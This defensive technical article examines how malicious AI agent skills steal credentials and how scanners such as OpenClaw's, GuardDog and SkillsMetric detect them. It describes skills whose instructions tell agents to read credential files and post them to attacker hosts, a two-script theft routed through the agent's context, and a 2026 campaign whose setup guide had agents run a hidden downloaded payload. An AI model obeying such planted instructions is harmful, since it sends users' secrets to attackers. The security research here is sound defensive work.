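# Detecting malicious agent skills that read credentials and contact untrusted servers

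## What agent skills are and how they can steal credentials

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a particular kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or querying a database. The agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, open files and send network requests on its user's computer. Many skills come from strangers, who publish them in public registries like those for software packages. A malicious skill can read a password, key or access token on the user's machine and send it to a server the skill's author controls.

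To steal a credential this way, a skill must read it and contact a server. Many detectors therefore flag any skill that contains both actions, without proving that it sends the credential to the server. This check takes little computation, but it misses some thefts because the two actions never appear in one place, and it flags many harmless skills that contain both.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

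Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) presented the format for agents built on the company's Claude models. Anthropic released the format as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by text instructions in any format. The skill's author may also add executable code in a `scripts` folder, documentation in `references`, and templates or data in `assets`.

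The agent loads a skill in stages. At startup it places only the name and description of each installed skill in its context, the text that the model works from when it chooses its next step. If a task seems to match a skill, the agent reads all of that skill's SKILL.md. It opens the skill's other files only when the instructions call for them. Anthropic points out that the agent can also run a bundled script without reading it. This saves space in the context, but the model may execute code it has never examined.

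The host program, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, runs a skill's commands on the user's machine with the user's privileges (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*). A skill's script can therefore open any key file the user can open. Security researchers call this arrangement ambient authority: the skill inherits all of the host process's permissions, and nobody approves its access to each credential separately.

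A skill's written instructions can be as dangerous as its scripts. A sentence in SKILL.md can tell the agent to open a credential file and send its contents to an untrusted server, and an agent that complies will use its own file and network tools to do it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that attackers using malicious skills don't need a software flaw. A sandbox that keeps the agent away from credentials and limits its network access would reduce the danger, but many agents run directly in the user's normal environment.

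### Two weather skills

Two small invented skills illustrate the problem. Both report the weather for a city, but `storm-report` is malicious and `sun-report` is its harmless counterpart.

| | `storm-report` | `sun-report` |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Report the weather for a city | Report the weather for a city |
| Secret it reads | The user's cloud credential file, `~/.aws/credentials` | Its own weather API key, from an environment variable |
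| Network requests | Fetches a forecast from the weather service, then posts the credentials to an unknown host | Sends the key to the weather service to fetch a forecast |
| What the user sees | A correct forecast | A correct forecast |

Skills much like `storm-report` have been found in the wild. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) described a "Weather Data Fetcher" for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The skill fetched genuine forecasts, but it also sent the weather data to an outside address together with the user's `.env` file, where developers commonly keep access tokens. The security company Socket reported similar behavior in its audit of *weather-data-fetcher* (2026), a skill listed in the skills.sh registry. The script read OpenClaw's `.env` file, posted it to a hardcoded address and also printed its contents.

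### Co-occurrence and data flow

A sensitive read is any access to a local secret, such as an SSH key (which lets its holder log in to remote machines), a cloud credential file, a `.env` file or an environment variable holding a token. An untrusted call is a network request to a destination that is neither on an allowlist nor explained by the skill's stated purpose. The scope is the file, skill, set of installed skills or agent session in which a detector looks for the two together.

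Write *R(S)* for the sensitive reads in a scope *S*, and *C(S)* for the untrusted calls. A co-occurrence rule fires when

∃ *r* ∈ *R(S)* and ∃ *c* ∈ *C(S)*.

A data flow also needs a path:

∃ *r* ∈ *R(S)* and ∃ *c* ∈ *C(S)* such that *r* ⇝ *c*.

The arrow stands for a data-flow path, a chain of operations from *r* to *c* in which each step passes the secret, or something computed from it, to the next. Encoding the secret along the way does not break the chain. Li and colleagues use a formulation with a refinement from program analysis, which excludes any path that goes through a sanitizer, such as a function that blacks out the secret.

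Every flow within a scope is also a co-occurrence, but a co-occurrence can happen without a flow. For example, a backup skill might read cloud credentials to log in to the user's storage and separately send an anonymous crash report to a host its description never mentions. This skill shows both signals but leaks no secret. Such coincidences are more common when the scope is a whole skill rather than a single file, because a skill also includes pairs whose two signals are in different files.

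`storm-report` meets both conditions, while `sun-report` meets neither because its stated purpose explains its only network request. A detector that treats every network request as suspect will flag `sun-report` too. Tracing the data would not prevent this false positive, since the skill does send an API key to the weather service. Both skills have a path from a credential to the network, so a detector has to distinguish them by the destination and the skill's purpose.

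### The agent's context as a hidden channel

Suppose `storm-report` has two scripts instead of one. The first reads the credential file and prints it as "diagnostic output". The second takes text as an argument and posts it to the unknown host. SKILL.md tells the agent to run the first script and pass its output to the second.

Nothing in the code now connects the credential read to the network call, so an analyst who examines only the scripts won't see the link. The first script prints its result, and the second takes an argument that could have come from anywhere. The agent carries the data between them. The host program captures the first script's output and inserts it into the model's context, and the model then copies it into the command that runs the second script.

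Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found this channel open in many real skills. They sampled 17,022 skills, ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials and confirmed that 520 exposed secrets. In 394 of these, credentials appeared in printed output, which then entered the agent's context. Detecting 76.3% of the 520 cases required reading the instructions and the code together. Only 83 of the 520 skills were malicious. Most of the others exposed secrets through carelessness, chiefly because developers left debugging messages in place. The figures therefore show that secrets enter the context, but are much weaker evidence of how often thieves extract them that way.

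Li and colleagues found fewer such leaks when they searched all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Their static query singled out 433 skills with signs of a credential near a print statement, and manual review confirmed leaks in 22. They estimate that about 125 of the flagged skills without such signs also leak credentials. Running a skill can reveal secrets that exist only at run time, so the difference between the two studies' results is partly due to their methods.

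Another of their experiments is relevant to the second half of the channel, where text moves from the context back into a command. They planted instructions in outside content and gave it to an agent using 200 flagged skills. In 48.5% of the skills, the agent ran the planted payload, nearly always because it had copied the text into a shell command. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and current models may resist better. Still, copying text from the context into a command, which the split `storm-report` relies on, is ordinary agent behaviour.

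The model does not have to copy data exactly, either. Taint analysis marks sensitive data at its source and traditionally tracks it through a program's memory. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that this stops working once data passes through a language model, which may summarise, translate or reword it until no matching string survives. Data can also influence which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call. An agent with long-term memory can store a confidential figure in one session and put it into a report days later, when a monitor that tracks only a single session can no longer trace the figure's origin.

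### What confirmed malicious skills do

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, measured how far real attacks resemble `storm-report`. They collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, using text matching for code and a language model for manipulative instructions. This left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container containing fake credentials, recording network traffic and file access, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers then independently studied the logs and code, and a skill counted as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. This confirmed 157 malicious skills, all of which the registries later removed.

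The 157 skills contain 632 "vulnerabilities", an average of 4.03 each. The word is slightly misleading, since each one is a labelled instance of an attack technique, not an accidental weakness. The researchers computed odds ratios to see which techniques occur together. The counts for credential harvesting and transmission to an outside server were as follows.

| | Transmission | No transmission |
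|---|---|---|
| Credential harvesting | 58 | 43 |
| No credential harvesting | 21 | 35 |

The odds ratio multiplies the two cells where the techniques agree (both present, both absent) and divides by the product of the other two:

OR = (58 × 35) / (43 × 21) ≈ 2.2.

Among skills that harvest credentials, 57% also transmit data, compared with 38% of the rest, a ratio of about 1.5. Liu and colleagues overstate this when they write that harvesting credentials makes transmission 2.2 times more likely. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if there were no association, has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.09 to 4.66. Correcting for the 91 pairs of techniques they count would lower the usual significance threshold to about 0.0005, yet they write that the association (p = 0.020) remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

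A larger limitation for detection is that all 157 skills are malicious, so the odds ratio doesn't show whether the pair separates malicious skills from harmless ones. Only 58 of the 157 (37%) have both techniques, and counting every technique for obtaining credentials and every technique for sending data out raises the total to 67 (43%). Going by these labels, even a perfect rule for detecting the pair, applied to one skill at a time, would miss more than half of the confirmed attacks.

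Part of the explanation is that attackers have different goals. The 110 skills that the researchers call data thieves download and run outside code, but do not try to override the agent's instructions. They often harvest credentials and send data to fixed addresses. The 16 agent hijackers override the agent's instructions without downloading code. One email skill told the agent to blind-copy messages to an attacker's address without asking the user or mentioning it. This does not involve a credential file, so a rule triggered by sensitive reads would not detect it.

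The profile of the data thief may not be representative, because one publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills from a common template. The published counts imply that at least 75 of the 110 data thieves came from that publisher. The true total is also at least 157 and possibly much higher, because two researchers reviewed a sample of the candidates that had failed confirmation and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that the short test had not set off.

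### A credential theft in July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a campaign that shows how a theft can evade a rule that inspects the skill's own files. On July 2, 2026, an attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike account. The account's skills appeared on July 5 on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. They were at first clean copies of the originals, and they began to accumulate installs.

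On July 11 the attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the collection. It contained instructions for agents to download encoded text from a look-alike server, decode it, run it and delete it, all presented as part of the supported installation. The downloaded program searched 127 locations on a Mac or Linux machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, `.env` files and other secrets, and sent what it found to the same server. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, and some led to the guide only through another skill.

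By early August the registry displayed more than 1.7 million installs for the family. That figure is the total number of installs across related skills, not the number of distinct users, and Zenity Labs could not determine how many victims there were. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns the code host GitHub, removed the reported material within 12 hours of hearing about it.

The call to an untrusted server was visible in the poisoned guide, but the reads of sensitive data were in a program that arrived only at run time. A rule that looks for both together in the skill's files would have found only the call. A monitor covering the whole agent session could have observed both. A scan of the skills on July 5 would have found neither, because the attack was not there yet.

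### Measuring a detector's errors

Recall is the share of malicious skills that a detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The false positive rate is the share of harmless skills that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all examined skills that are malicious.

In a collection of only `storm-report` and `sun-report`, a rule that flags any skill with a secret read and a network request has 100% recall, 50% precision, and a 100% false positive rate. The base rate in that collection is 50%, far higher than in a real registry. The 157 confirmed malicious skills make up 0.16% of the collection they came from. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), the security company ESET classed more than 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills as directly malicious, or about one in 300. When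 malicious skills are this rare, even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

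## OpenClaw's scanner: a secret read and a network call in one file

In early 2026, OpenClaw's developers added a scanner to OpenClaw that looks for a read and a network request in the same file. They introduced it in security pull request 9806 to check both skills and plugins, which are code packages that extend OpenClaw itself. The scanner searches the text of each file with regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns of characters. It does not run the code or work out what its functions and variables do.

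The scanner has eight rules, most of them for things like shell commands, cryptocurrency mining and obfuscated code. Two look for a read paired with a network request:

| Rule | Severity | Read pattern | Network pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| `potential-exfiltration` | Warn | `readFile` or `readFileSync` | `fetch`, `post` or `http.request` |
| `env-harvesting` | Critical | `process.env` | `fetch`, `post` or `http.request` |

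`readFile` and `readFileSync` load a file from disk in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. `process.env` holds the program's environment variables. `fetch` and `http.request` make network requests, and programs generally use POST requests to upload data.

### How the scan works

Given a skill's folder, the scanner goes through these steps:

1. It collects up to 500 files with a JavaScript or TypeScript extension, such as `.js`, `.ts` or `.jsx`. It passes over hidden files and folders, and anything in `node_modules`, where JavaScript projects keep downloaded dependencies. It then drops any file larger than 1 MiB.
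2. It tests a rule's read pattern against the whole text of a file. If the pattern does not match, the rule is finished with that file.
3. It tests the network pattern against the same text.
4. If both match, it goes back to the first line that matches the read pattern and reports one finding. The finding gives the rule, its severity, the file, the line number and up to 120 characters of the line.

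Write *A(f)* if the read pattern matches anywhere in file *f*, and *B(f)* if the network pattern does. The rule fires when

*A(f)* ∧ *B(f)*.

The scanner flags the file regardless of the order of the read and the request or the distance between them. The request can come 900 lines before the read, in an unrelated function.

The scanner's two rules detect any file read, or any use of an environment variable, in the same file as a word associated with networking. This is a looser condition than a sensitive read together with an untrusted call. The scanner has no list of files that hold secrets, so it treats reading a table of city names the same as reading an SSH key. It also has no allowlist of destinations and never extracts the address that a request goes to.

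The scanner's finding identifies the read but not the network request, so a reviewer who wants to know the destination has to search the file for it. The finding may also identify the wrong read. If a file checks `process.env.NODE_ENV`, a setting that distinguishes test runs from live ones, on line 3 and reads a cloud token on line 90, the scanner reports only line 3 under that rule.

### The two weather skills

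Suppose that `storm-report` and `sun-report` each consist of a SKILL.md and one JavaScript file. These are the important lines of `sun-report`, the harmless skill:

```js
const key = process.env.WEATHER_API_KEY;
const reply = await fetch(forecastUrl(city, key));
```

The first line matches `process.env` and the second matches `fetch`, so the scanner reports possible credential harvesting at the critical level. `storm-report` matches the other rule because it loads the user's cloud credentials with `readFileSync` and posts them to the unknown host with `fetch`.

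| | `storm-report` | `sun-report` |
|---|---|---|
| `readFile` or `readFileSync` | Yes | No |
| `process.env` | No | Yes |
| `fetch`, `post` or `http.request` | Yes | Yes |
| Finding | `potential-exfiltration` | `env-harvesting` |
| Severity | Warn | Critical |

The scanner rates the harmless skill as the more dangerous of the two. It would also give `storm-report` a critical finding if that skill used `process.env` for something unrelated to the theft, such as looking up the user's home folder.

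OpenClaw's installation messages make the problem worse. For critical findings, OpenClaw warns that the skill "contains dangerous code patterns" and gives the description, file and line of each. If a skill has only warn-level findings, OpenClaw counts them and suggests running a deeper audit. The user of `sun-report` therefore reads about possible credential harvesting, while the user of `storm-report` learns that the skill has one suspicious pattern.

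On these two skills, acting only on critical findings gives 0% recall and a 100% false positive rate. Acting on warnings as well raises recall to 100% but leaves the false positive rate at 100%.

`sun-report` handles its key in the usual way. Developers keep API keys in environment variables so that they don't publish them with their source code. A program that uses a weather, email or mapping service then has to read the variable and make a request, and if it does both in one file, it triggers the critical rule. Many environment variables, such as the one that holds the path to the user's home folder, aren't secret.

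Ranking the environment above ordinary files makes some sense, since environment variables often hold tokens and most files don't. But which variables the code reads matters a great deal. The developers' own test for `env-harvesting` converts the entire environment to text and posts it to a made-up hostile server, which a weather skill has no reason to do. A rule that flagged only code copying the whole environment would still catch this test case and would not flag `sun-report`, but it would miss code that reads one valuable token by name.

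The developers tested for one kind of false positive with a file that makes a plain web request but contains no read, which the scanner correctly passes. None of their tests includes a program that sends its own key to the service that issued it.

### Matches in comments and names

The network pattern ignores capitalisation and accepts `fetch` and `post` wherever they stand as whole words. It therefore matches comments, variable names and text that the program displays. This fragment contains no network code:

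```js
// Load the city list, then post-process the names.
const cities = JSON.parse(readFileSync("cities.json", "utf8"));
```

The hyphen ends the word "post", so the comment matches the network pattern. `readFileSync` matches the read pattern, and the scanner warns of possible data exfiltration. A skill that formats blog articles could trigger the same rule if it stores each article in a variable called `post`. The read patterns also match comments, so a comment that mentions `process.env` counts as a use of it.

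A tighter pattern would remove many of these matches. The scanner's rule for shell commands already requires an opening parenthesis after the function's name, so it matches `exec(` but not a passing mention of "exec". Adding the same requirement for both `fetch` and `post` would stop the scanner from flagging the city list, but not `sun-report`, which actually calls `fetch`.

### Files the scanner does not open

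Scanning only JavaScript and TypeScript suits OpenClaw's plugins, which are JavaScript packages, but works less well for skills, whose scripts can be in any language the user's machine can run. A Python or shell version of `storm-report` could read the same credentials and contact the same host without producing a finding.

OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the documentation for a later scanning tool, uses a malicious demonstration skill from the security company Trail of Bits as an example. The skill, `csv-summarizer`, is supposed to summarise a table, but its Python script also prints every environment variable, which would put any secrets they contain into the agent's context. The 9806 scanner would not open that script. Translating it into JavaScript would not trigger `env-harvesting` either, because printing is not a network request.

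The scanner also skips SKILL.md, and one of its tests checks that it rejects files ending in `.md`. If `storm-report` had no scripts and its SKILL.md told the agent to open the credential file and send it off, the scanner would have nothing to examine. OpenClaw prints a scan result at installation only if there are findings or the scan fails, so a user can't tell a skill that passed from one in which the scanner read no files.

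A third gap is that the scanner can miss an attack split across files, even when it opens all of them. In the two-script version of `storm-report`, one script reads the credentials but has no network word, and the other posts them but has no read. The scanner checks for *A* and *B* within each file separately, so neither script triggers a rule.

### Widening the scope to the whole skill

The obvious remedy is to look for the two patterns anywhere in the skill. For a skill with files *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the existing rule fires when

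∃ *i* such that *A(fᵢ)* ∧ *B(fᵢ)*,

and the wider one would fire when

(∃ *i* such that *A(fᵢ)*) ∧ (∃ *j* such that *B(fⱼ)*).

Any skill that meets the narrower condition also meets the wider one, so widening the scope can only add findings. It would catch the two-script `storm-report` but keep every false positive the scanner already produces.

How many new ones it adds depends on the size of the skill. As a rough illustration, suppose that each code file in a harmless skill contains the read pattern with probability *a* and the network pattern with probability *b*, all independently. The chances of a false positive are then

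file scope: 1 − (1 − *ab*)ⁿ

skill scope: [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − *b*)ⁿ].

With *a* = *b* = 0.2, a skill with one file has a 4% chance of being flagged under either rule. With ten files, the chance is 34% at file scope and 80% at skill scope. Real files are not independent. Programmers tend to put the code that looks up a key next to the code that uses it, which narrows the difference because the file-scope rule already flags those skills. Still, a large skill nearly always contains a file read somewhere and a network request somewhere else.

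Combining a skill's JavaScript files before scanning would also have limited benefit. More than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed don't contain both a secret read and a network call, even across all their files. It also would not help detect a theft that depends on SKILL.md or a Python script.

The scanner could also read those files, but its present patterns would not work well on them. The instructions of `sun-report` might well tell the agent to "fetch the forecast", which matches the network pattern. With SKILL.md included, `B` would hold for a large share of skills that use the internet, and any script in them that opens a settings file would meet the other condition. Instructions need their own patterns, such as the path of a credential file. Even these can match harmless skills, since the setup notes of a genuine cloud-storage skill may name the same file.

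A less drastic option is to group files that import one another. This would catch a program that splits the read and the request between two modules, without pairing unrelated scripts. It would miss the two-script `storm-report`, because neither script imports the other. To catch that, a detector has to use skill scope and accept its false positives, or read the instructions that link the scripts. With skill scope, it could report a pair split across files at a lower severity and show both lines, so that a reviewer can quickly dismiss a coincidence.

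### What a finding did at installation

The original scanner could not block an installation. A comment in the plugin installation code reads "warn-only; never blocks install", and OpenClaw treated skills the same way. It scanned a skill's folder before installing the extra programs or packages that the skill requires. It then ran the installer whatever the result, and its setup program displayed the warnings after the installer had finished. If the scan crashed, OpenClaw reported the failure and continued with the installation.

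Users could also scan the skills and plugins they already had by running `openclaw security audit --deep`. Without `--deep`, the audit skipped the code scan. Both the audit and the installer dropped warn-level findings whenever the same skill had a critical one. So if a skill sent a stolen file to an untrusted server and also used an ordinary API key, the audit could list only the API key.

Given how the rules treat `sun-report`, they could support little more than a warning. OpenClaw nevertheless moved to blocking for plugins. Its *Plugins* documentation, as of May 2026, describes an installer that stopped at critical findings unless the user added the option `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`, which it recommends for "false positives in the built-in dangerous-code scanner". If `env-harvesting` was still critical by then, a plugin that did the same job as `sun-report` would have needed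 the override. Users who habitually add such an option for harmless packages are likely to add it for a malicious one. The command for downloading skills from ClawHub followed a separate procedure.

Once a scan could block a plugin, a crashed scan became a security concern. GitHub's advisory *Security Scan Failure Does Not Block Plugin Installation (Fail-Open)* (2026) describes how installation continued when the scan failed, which the original developers had written a test to guarantee. The problem affected versions up to 2026.3.28, and version 2026.3.31 fixed it. The advisory rates the severity as low because an operator still had to choose an untrusted package and could see that the scan had failed.

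OpenClaw has since removed the scanner from installation, including the two rules from pull request 9806. According to OpenClaw's *Install plugins* documentation from October 2026, the override option no longer has any effect. OpenClaw's August description of `security audit --deep` covers configuration, permissions and network exposure, but doesn't mention a code scan for skills.

Their replacement is a setting called `security.installPolicy`, which lets OpenClaw's operator supply their own check. The check applies to skills as well as plugins, and it can allow an installation, block it or return a warning. After a warning, OpenClaw prints the reasons and asks the user to type a confirmation that includes the skill's name. If nobody is at the terminal to answer, a direct install command stops. An operator could still use a co-occurrence rule as this check, and its finding could then prevent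 the installation. The operator would also have to deal with every skill like `sun-report`.

### The same pair on ClawHub

The ClawHub registry adopted similar rules on its own servers. *Skill Scanning Is Not a Security Boundary*, an analysis by the security company CertiK, examined the version that was public by March 8, 2026. That version treats `process.env` together with network activity as critical, and counts `fetch`, `http.request` and `axios` as network activity. The installer's pattern does not include `axios`, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. Another rule looks for file reads combined with outbound requests. `sun-report` matches the critical rule here too.

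Unlike an installer, a registry can withhold a malicious skill from everybody instead of relying on each user to heed a warning. ClawHub did not use these text rules alone to judge skills. According to CertiK, it combined the verdict of its own system, which included a review by an AI model, with that of VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. It blocked access to skills it treated as malicious. If VirusTotal considered a skill suspicious, users had to confirm the installation, but CertiK found that the warnings were inconsistent when only ClawHub's own system flagged the skill as suspicious.

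VirusTotal could also take hours or even days to finish, and the skill could already be public by then. CertiK demonstrated the problem with a skill containing a deliberate security flaw. The skill installed without a meaningful warning, even though ClawHub's own system had correctly marked it suspicious and VirusTotal's verdict was still pending. The demonstration doesn't test the pair rule, because the flaw was not a credential read paired with a request.

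CertiK also found that small rewrites could get code past the static rules without changing its behaviour, so a scan with no findings is weak evidence that a skill is safe. CertiK concludes that scanning is useful for sorting skills and catching crude attacks, but that protection should come from running skills in isolation with limited permissions.

ClawHub still uses a text scanner, `clawscan-static`. In July 2026, OpenClaw said the registry ran it in production alongside NVIDIA's SkillSpector, and that an AI model then weighed the results of both. The documentation describes `clawscan-static` as a deterministic scanner for "high-signal risky skill patterns" but does not list the patterns, so it is unclear whether the March rule survives unchanged. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* documentation from November 2026 still lists `clawscan-static`, along with a scanner from Tencent.

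In the same documentation, OpenClaw acknowledges that many useful tools need credentials and outside services, and it judges a skill by whether its powers are expected, disclosed and proportionate to its purpose. Under this standard, a weather skill may read its own API key but not the user's cloud credentials. `env-harvesting` could not make that distinction, since in 9806 it assigned the higher severity to `process.env` next to `fetch` in either case.

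## GuardDog and SkillsMetric: scores for signals found together

GuardDog judges software packages by which signals appear together, and a scanner for agent skills could use the same method. OpenClaw's rules gave every matching pair a fixed severity. GuardDog instead rates each package from 0 to 10, so a network request paired with a credential file can score higher than one paired with an ordinary setting. SkillsMetric, a research tool, scores agent skills themselves from 0 to 100.

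### Capabilities and threats

GuardDog is an open-source scanner from the monitoring company Datadog that covers package registries such as npm (JavaScript) and PyPI (Python). Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) describes two types of rule. Capability rules detect what code can do, such as make outbound network requests or read the clipboard. Threat rules detect suspicious signs, such as sensitive file names or environment variables, or domains with unusual endings. Both types are patterns for YARA, a tool that malware analysts use to search files for known strings and byte sequences.

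Either signal alone is weak, because a network library has to make requests and the name of a credential file can appear in documentation or test data. When a capability and a threat appear in the same file, GuardDog combines them into what Datadog calls a risk. PyPI's *GuardDog* page (version 3.2.0, August 2026) describes the pair as "code that can and will do something malicious". That overstates the evidence, since GuardDog does not trace data between the two matches.

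GuardDog also treats a capability and a threat in different files as a risk, but it lowers the severity, probably because unrelated pairs are more common across files than within one file.

GuardDog can identify a risk from network access and a suspicious domain alone, although both concern only sending stolen data, not reading it. It considers reading and sending together when it assigns risks to the stages of an attack. Initial access and execution are early stages, credential access is a middle stage, and exfiltration is a late one. A package that steals a key should therefore have risks in both the middle and late stages.

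DefectDojo is a program that collects findings from many scanners, including GuardDog. According to its *GuardDog* documentation, it gives an unpaired threat match medium severity but records an unpaired capability match only as information.

### Scoring the weather skills

GuardDog computes its score from four factors:

| Factor | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 30% | The most severe risk in the package |
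| Attack chain | 20% | How many stages of an attack are present |
| Specificity | 30% | How typical the matched code is of malware |
| Sophistication | 20% | How advanced the techniques are |

Let *V*, *A*, *P* and *H* stand for the four factors in that order, each on a scale from 0 to 10. If GuardDog simply adds them up by weight, the score is

*G* = 0.30*V* + 0.20*A* + 0.30*P* + 0.20*H*.

Datadog's announcement describes a package that scores below 5 as probably harmless, one between 5 and 7 as suspicious, and one above 7 as probably malicious.

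The factor values below are invented to show the arithmetic. The middle column is the two-script version of `storm-report`.

| | `storm-report` | `storm-report`, split | `sun-report` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack chain | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Specificity | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Sophistication | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Score | 7.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 |

With these inputs, the malicious skill scores well above the harmless one, whereas OpenClaw's scanner ranked the harmless one higher. Most of the difference in scores comes from severity and specificity. Few weather programs have a reason to name `~/.aws/credentials`, while reading an API key from the environment is routine. If no threat rule matches the name `WEATHER_API_KEY`, `sun-report` has no risk and scores 0.

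`storm-report`'s score of 7.3 is high risk according to Datadog's June announcement but medium risk according to PyPI's page for version 3.2.0, which puts the lower boundary at 3 and starts high risk at 7.6. The weights have also changed. PyPI's page for a pre-release of version 3.0 gave severity and specificity 25% each and the attack chain 30%. Those weights would give `storm-report` 7.25 instead of 7.3, so the choice of threshold matters far more here than the choice of weights.

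GuardDog would also need changes before it could scan skills properly. By default, its YARA rules skip files ending in `.md`, `.txt`, `.json` and `.yaml`, so they would not scan SKILL.md. A user can change the list, but rules that look for suspicious code would still miss most plain-English instructions.

### How Datadog tests GuardDog

GuardDog 2.0 listed every matching rule without ranking them by importance or giving an overall judgement. Datadog considered this a mistake because it had always meant the rules to be weak signals. The announcement's two examples of version 3.0 are easy cases, with scores far from either threshold. React, a popular JavaScript library, scores 0.0. A compromised release of litellm, a Python library for calling AI models, scores 10.0, with 30 risks found.

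For a harder test, Datadog runs GuardDog every night on known malicious and known harmless packages and measures precision, recall and two statistics that combine them. The malicious packages come from the company's public collection of more than 27,000. Many of these are nearly identical, so Datadog groups similar packages using TLSH, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, and then samples a fixed number of groups.

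Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, 85 of them built from one publisher's template. A detector that recognised only that template would have 54% recall on the 157. If the 85 were counted as one group and the other 72 skills were all different, its recall would be 1 in 73, or 1.4%. The 54% describes how much of a past campaign the detector would have caught, but the 1.4% is a better guide to how it would handle an attack by someone else.

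In their conference talk *I will find you and I will flag you*, Datadog engineers Tafani-Dereeper and Doutre (2026) say GuardDog version 3 has "greater accuracy" but give no figure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, independently tested an older version on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages and measured 97.0% precision and 89.9% recall. On another test set, listed by the benchmark site Wizwand, GuardDog's precision was only 67.5%, and its recall was 85.4%.

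The npm figures probably overstate GuardDog's performance, because the researchers used GuardDog and a second scanner to find the code that their experts then judged. The figures also don't apply to version 3.0. The older GuardDog used Semgrep, a tool that matches the structure of code, and some of its rules traced data from a sensitive source to the network. Datadog dropped Semgrep because it was slow on large packages and because Datadog's own rules fitted known malware too closely.

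Guo and colleagues attribute the older version's good balance to data tracing. But they also report that two of its 22 rules produced over 90% of its detections. One flags scripts that run automatically at installation, the other flags suspicious links, and neither checks for secrets. The skill format also has no equivalent of npm's automatic install scripts, so good results on packages may be weak evidence of how well the tool detects stolen credentials in skills.

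### SkillsMetric's five stages

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, applied scoring directly to skills. Their tool reads SKILL.md as well as any scripts, without running them, and examines the text in five stages:

1. **Pattern density.** More than 50 regular expressions search for dangerous commands, credential paths and similar text. The tool adjusts the result for length, so a long manual doesn't score highly just because it mentions `curl` a few times.
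2. **Statistical anomaly.** The tool measures properties such as entropy (how unpredictable the characters are) and how well the text compresses. Encrypted or encoded material stands out.
3. **Data-flow taint.** It looks for a chain in which code reads a secret, transforms it and sends it away, for instance by encoding a password and posting it. A complete chain gets the maximum score.
4. **Import anomaly.** It flags unusual combinations of code libraries, such as Python's modules for web requests, encoding and operating-system access in one script.
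5. **Capability mismatch.** It compares what SKILL.md declares with what the code does.

The second and fourth stages depend on calibrated baselines, which are records of what harmless skills normally look like. For a measurement *x* in the second stage, the tool computes

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the average among harmless skills and *σ* the standard deviation. Suppose harmless skills average 4.6 bits of entropy per character with a standard deviation of 0.3. A skill at 5.5 bits has a *z* of 3, so it is three standard deviations above normal. The baseline saves the developers from having to guess how much entropy is too much, but an unusual skill isn't necessarily malicious.

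The final score is

*S* = 0.15*s*₁ + 0.20*s*₂ + 0.30*s*₃ + 0.15*s*₄ + 0.10*s*₅ + bonus,

where *s*₁ to *s*₅ are the stage scores, effectively out of 100. The tool flags a skill at 25. The weights add up to 0.90, which leaves room for a bonus of up to 10 points.

### What the bonus rewards

SkillsMetric adds 5 points if two stages fire and 10 if three or more do. Chen and colleagues excluded the second stage from this count because whatever triggers it usually triggers the first as well.

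The bonus depends on agreement between methods of analysis, whichever signals they detect, so there is no specific bonus for credential access combined with network activity. If a skill contains a credential path and a `curl` command, and only the first stage flags them, the skill gets no bonus. The bonus is 5 points if the third stage also connects the two, and 10 if the code contradicts the skill's description as well.

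This is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because one ordinary piece of code can set off several stages. A credential path is both a dangerous pattern for the first stage and a possible source for the third, and a network library can affect the third, fourth and fifth. The researchers' argument for excluding the second stage applies, at least partly, to the others.

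The weather skills show the effect, again with invented stage scores:

| | Weight | `storm-report` | `sun-report` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern density | 0.15 | 40 | 20 |
| Statistical anomaly | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Data-flow taint | 0.30 | 70 | 70 |
| Import anomaly | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability mismatch | 0.10 | 60 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 33 | 24 |
| Bonus | | 10 | 5 |
| Score | | 43 | 29 |

Both skills read a secret and send it, so they get the same taint score. `sun-report` would have passed with 24 points, but the bonus lifts it over the threshold. Capability mismatch, the only stage that considers what the skill is for, has the lowest weight. The researchers chose that weight because skills describe their capabilities inconsistently, which makes the comparison noisy.

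*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) takes a more direct approach and names forbidden pairs. It defines "Credential Theft" as credential access together with outbound network access and rates it critical. It rates reading the environment together with outbound access one level lower, as high. This ranking is more sensible than OpenClaw's, although `sun-report` would still match the second pair.

### Results on labelled and real skills

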